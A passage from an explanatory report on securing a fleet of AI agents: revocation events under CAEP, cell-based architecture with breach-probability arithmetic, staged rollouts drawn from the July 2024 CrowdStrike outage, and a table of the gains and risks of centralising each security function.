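CAEP runs on the Shared Signals Framework, which handles delivery. According to *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications* (Tulshibagwale, 2025), the framework lets the sender and receiver agree on which events to exchange and verify that the stream between them works. Without that verification, a service that has received no revocations for an hour can't tell whether there were none or the connection has failed.

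Messages can also arrive late or get lost. If a revocation has to reach 100 enforcement points and each delivery succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them get it is only 37%. Retries would improve this a great deal, but an attacker who can block messages to one service may block the retries too. Short-lived tokens help because they expire even if no message arrives. The company can choose a token lifetime that suits its outages and rely on pushed events for ordinary revocations.

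In practice, CAEP's usefulness depends on which products support it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for session revocation, credential changes and device compliance, but a product doesn't have to support all three. A company would have to check whether its payment service can receive events about its agents.

An intruder at the centre can also use pushed events to shut agents out quickly, though these events should never raise an agent's permissions above the receiving service's own limits.

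### Dividing the fleet into cells

A company can also split the centre into cells, each a complete, independent copy of the system that serves some of the users. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* applies the same idea to computing as watertight bulkheads in a ship, which stop one hole from flooding the whole hull.

Suppose the company divides its 1,000 agents into ten cells of 100, each with its own control plane and its own 1% annual chance of compromise. One breach now compromises 100 agents instead of 1,000. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so the security team can expect a breach roughly once a decade instead of once a century. The average loss is still ten agents a year.

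| Arrangement | Chance of some breach | Chance of losing the whole fleet if causes are independent | The same chance if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten cells | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1% |
| 1,000 separate agents | Over 99.99% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

With a β of 10%, ten cells give the same protection against losing the whole fleet as 1,000 separate agents. Dividing the fleet further would still make each separate breach smaller, but to reduce the remaining 0.1% risk of total loss, the company would have to remove shared causes, for instance by using different software in some cells.

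Smaller cells also cost more to run. AWS lists added complexity, extra infrastructure and the need for specialised tools among their disadvantages. Security also suffers if the company spreads the same staff over ten control planes. If this raised each cell's risk from 1% to 2%, the average loss would double to 20 agents and the chance of some breach would rise to 18%. AWS argues that cells can become more reliable than one large system because they are small enough to test at full load and quick to repair. That argument is about accidental failures, and it isn't clear that it applies to attacks.

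Several shared parts can undo the division:

- **The router.** This component directs each request to the right cell. AWS describes it as a single point of failure and recommends making it as thin as possible, with no other job.
- **Administrators.** Ten consoles give little protection if one account can log in to all of them.
- **Identity.** An intruder with a common root key could impersonate agents in every cell, although federated authorities would avoid this.
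- **Databases and direct calls.** Cells that share a database fail with it, and an injection can travel through messages between cells.
- **Updates.** A bad version sent to every cell at once affects them all.

The company should therefore draw cell boundaries between the agents that interact least. Maria's invoice agent probably belongs in the same cell as the agent that checks supplier accounts, because they communicate all day and separating them would create the kind of link that cells are meant to avoid. AWS accepts that some requests will need more than one cell and suggests sending them back through the router, where the company could also check and limit them.

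### CrowdStrike and the case for staged updates

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 showed how quickly a shared update can disable separate machines. Each computer ran its own copy of Falcon, CrowdStrike's security program, but all of them took updates from CrowdStrike. These were ordinary Windows machines rather than AI agents, and no attacker was involved.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released configuration content to help Falcon collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The content made Falcon read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March and withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

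By then, the update had affected about 8.5 million computers, an average of 109,000 for each minute it was available. Microsoft estimated that they made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others kept restarting, which made them hard to repair remotely. CrowdStrike brought many customers back within hours, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows sensors to be online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

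If CrowdStrike had staged the update, sending it to 1% of these computers first and waiting, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still be a serious incident, but a hundredth of the size. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment stages and acceptance checks, and better automated tests, among the fixes.

The faulty file was configuration content, not a new version of the program. The equivalent for an agent fleet could be a new system prompt, a changed payment limit or a different AI model, any of which can break every agent without changing its code. These changes need to be released in stages, as software is. AWS updates a single machine first, then a fraction of the servers, and updates different zones on different days. A company with cells could start with one that does unimportant work.

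Small trials are good at catching faults that affect every machine, as CrowdStrike's did, but poor at catching rare ones. If an update breaks one agent in 100, a trial on ten agents has a 9.6% chance of revealing the fault, and a trial on 100 agents has a 63% chance. A staged rollout also won't catch malicious code that stays inactive until every agent has the update.

Delaying a security update leaves agents exposed to attack. Suppose the company tests a fix on ten agents for a day while attackers compromise 1% of unpatched agents a day. They will compromise about ten of the other 990. If the update has a 1% chance of breaking every agent, and the trial would reveal this, the delay also prevents an average of about ten failures. Since these numbers are about equal, the company has to compare the harm from each, and an agent that has stopped working is usually less dangerous than one under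 an attacker's control. If attackers compromise 5% a day, the company should probably shorten the trial to an hour or two.

An agent's machine can reduce the damage further by keeping the previous version and returning to it if the new one fails a basic check. The program that does this must not depend on the updated part, or it may fail too.

### Gains and risks by function

A company can make a different choice for each part of its security. It might issue identities centrally but check payments locally, or send updates cell by cell while keeping one command that stops the whole fleet.

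| Function | Gain from centralising it | Risk from centralising it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One complete register, and one place to cancel an agent's credentials | A stolen signing key lets an intruder impersonate any agent |
| Policy | Consistent rules that a small expert team can change quickly | One mistake or hijacked account can weaken every limit |
| Decision | Immediate revocation, and a view of behaviour across the fleet | An outage or overload stops all work that needs approval |
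| Enforcement | One gateway to maintain and one complete log | A single bypass avoids every check, and a gateway fault blocks all traffic |
| Updates | Urgent fixes reach every agent within minutes | Faulty or malicious versions spread just as fast |
| Emergency stop | One command halts all agents, including those nobody yet suspects | An intruder can halt the business, and a lost connection can block the command |
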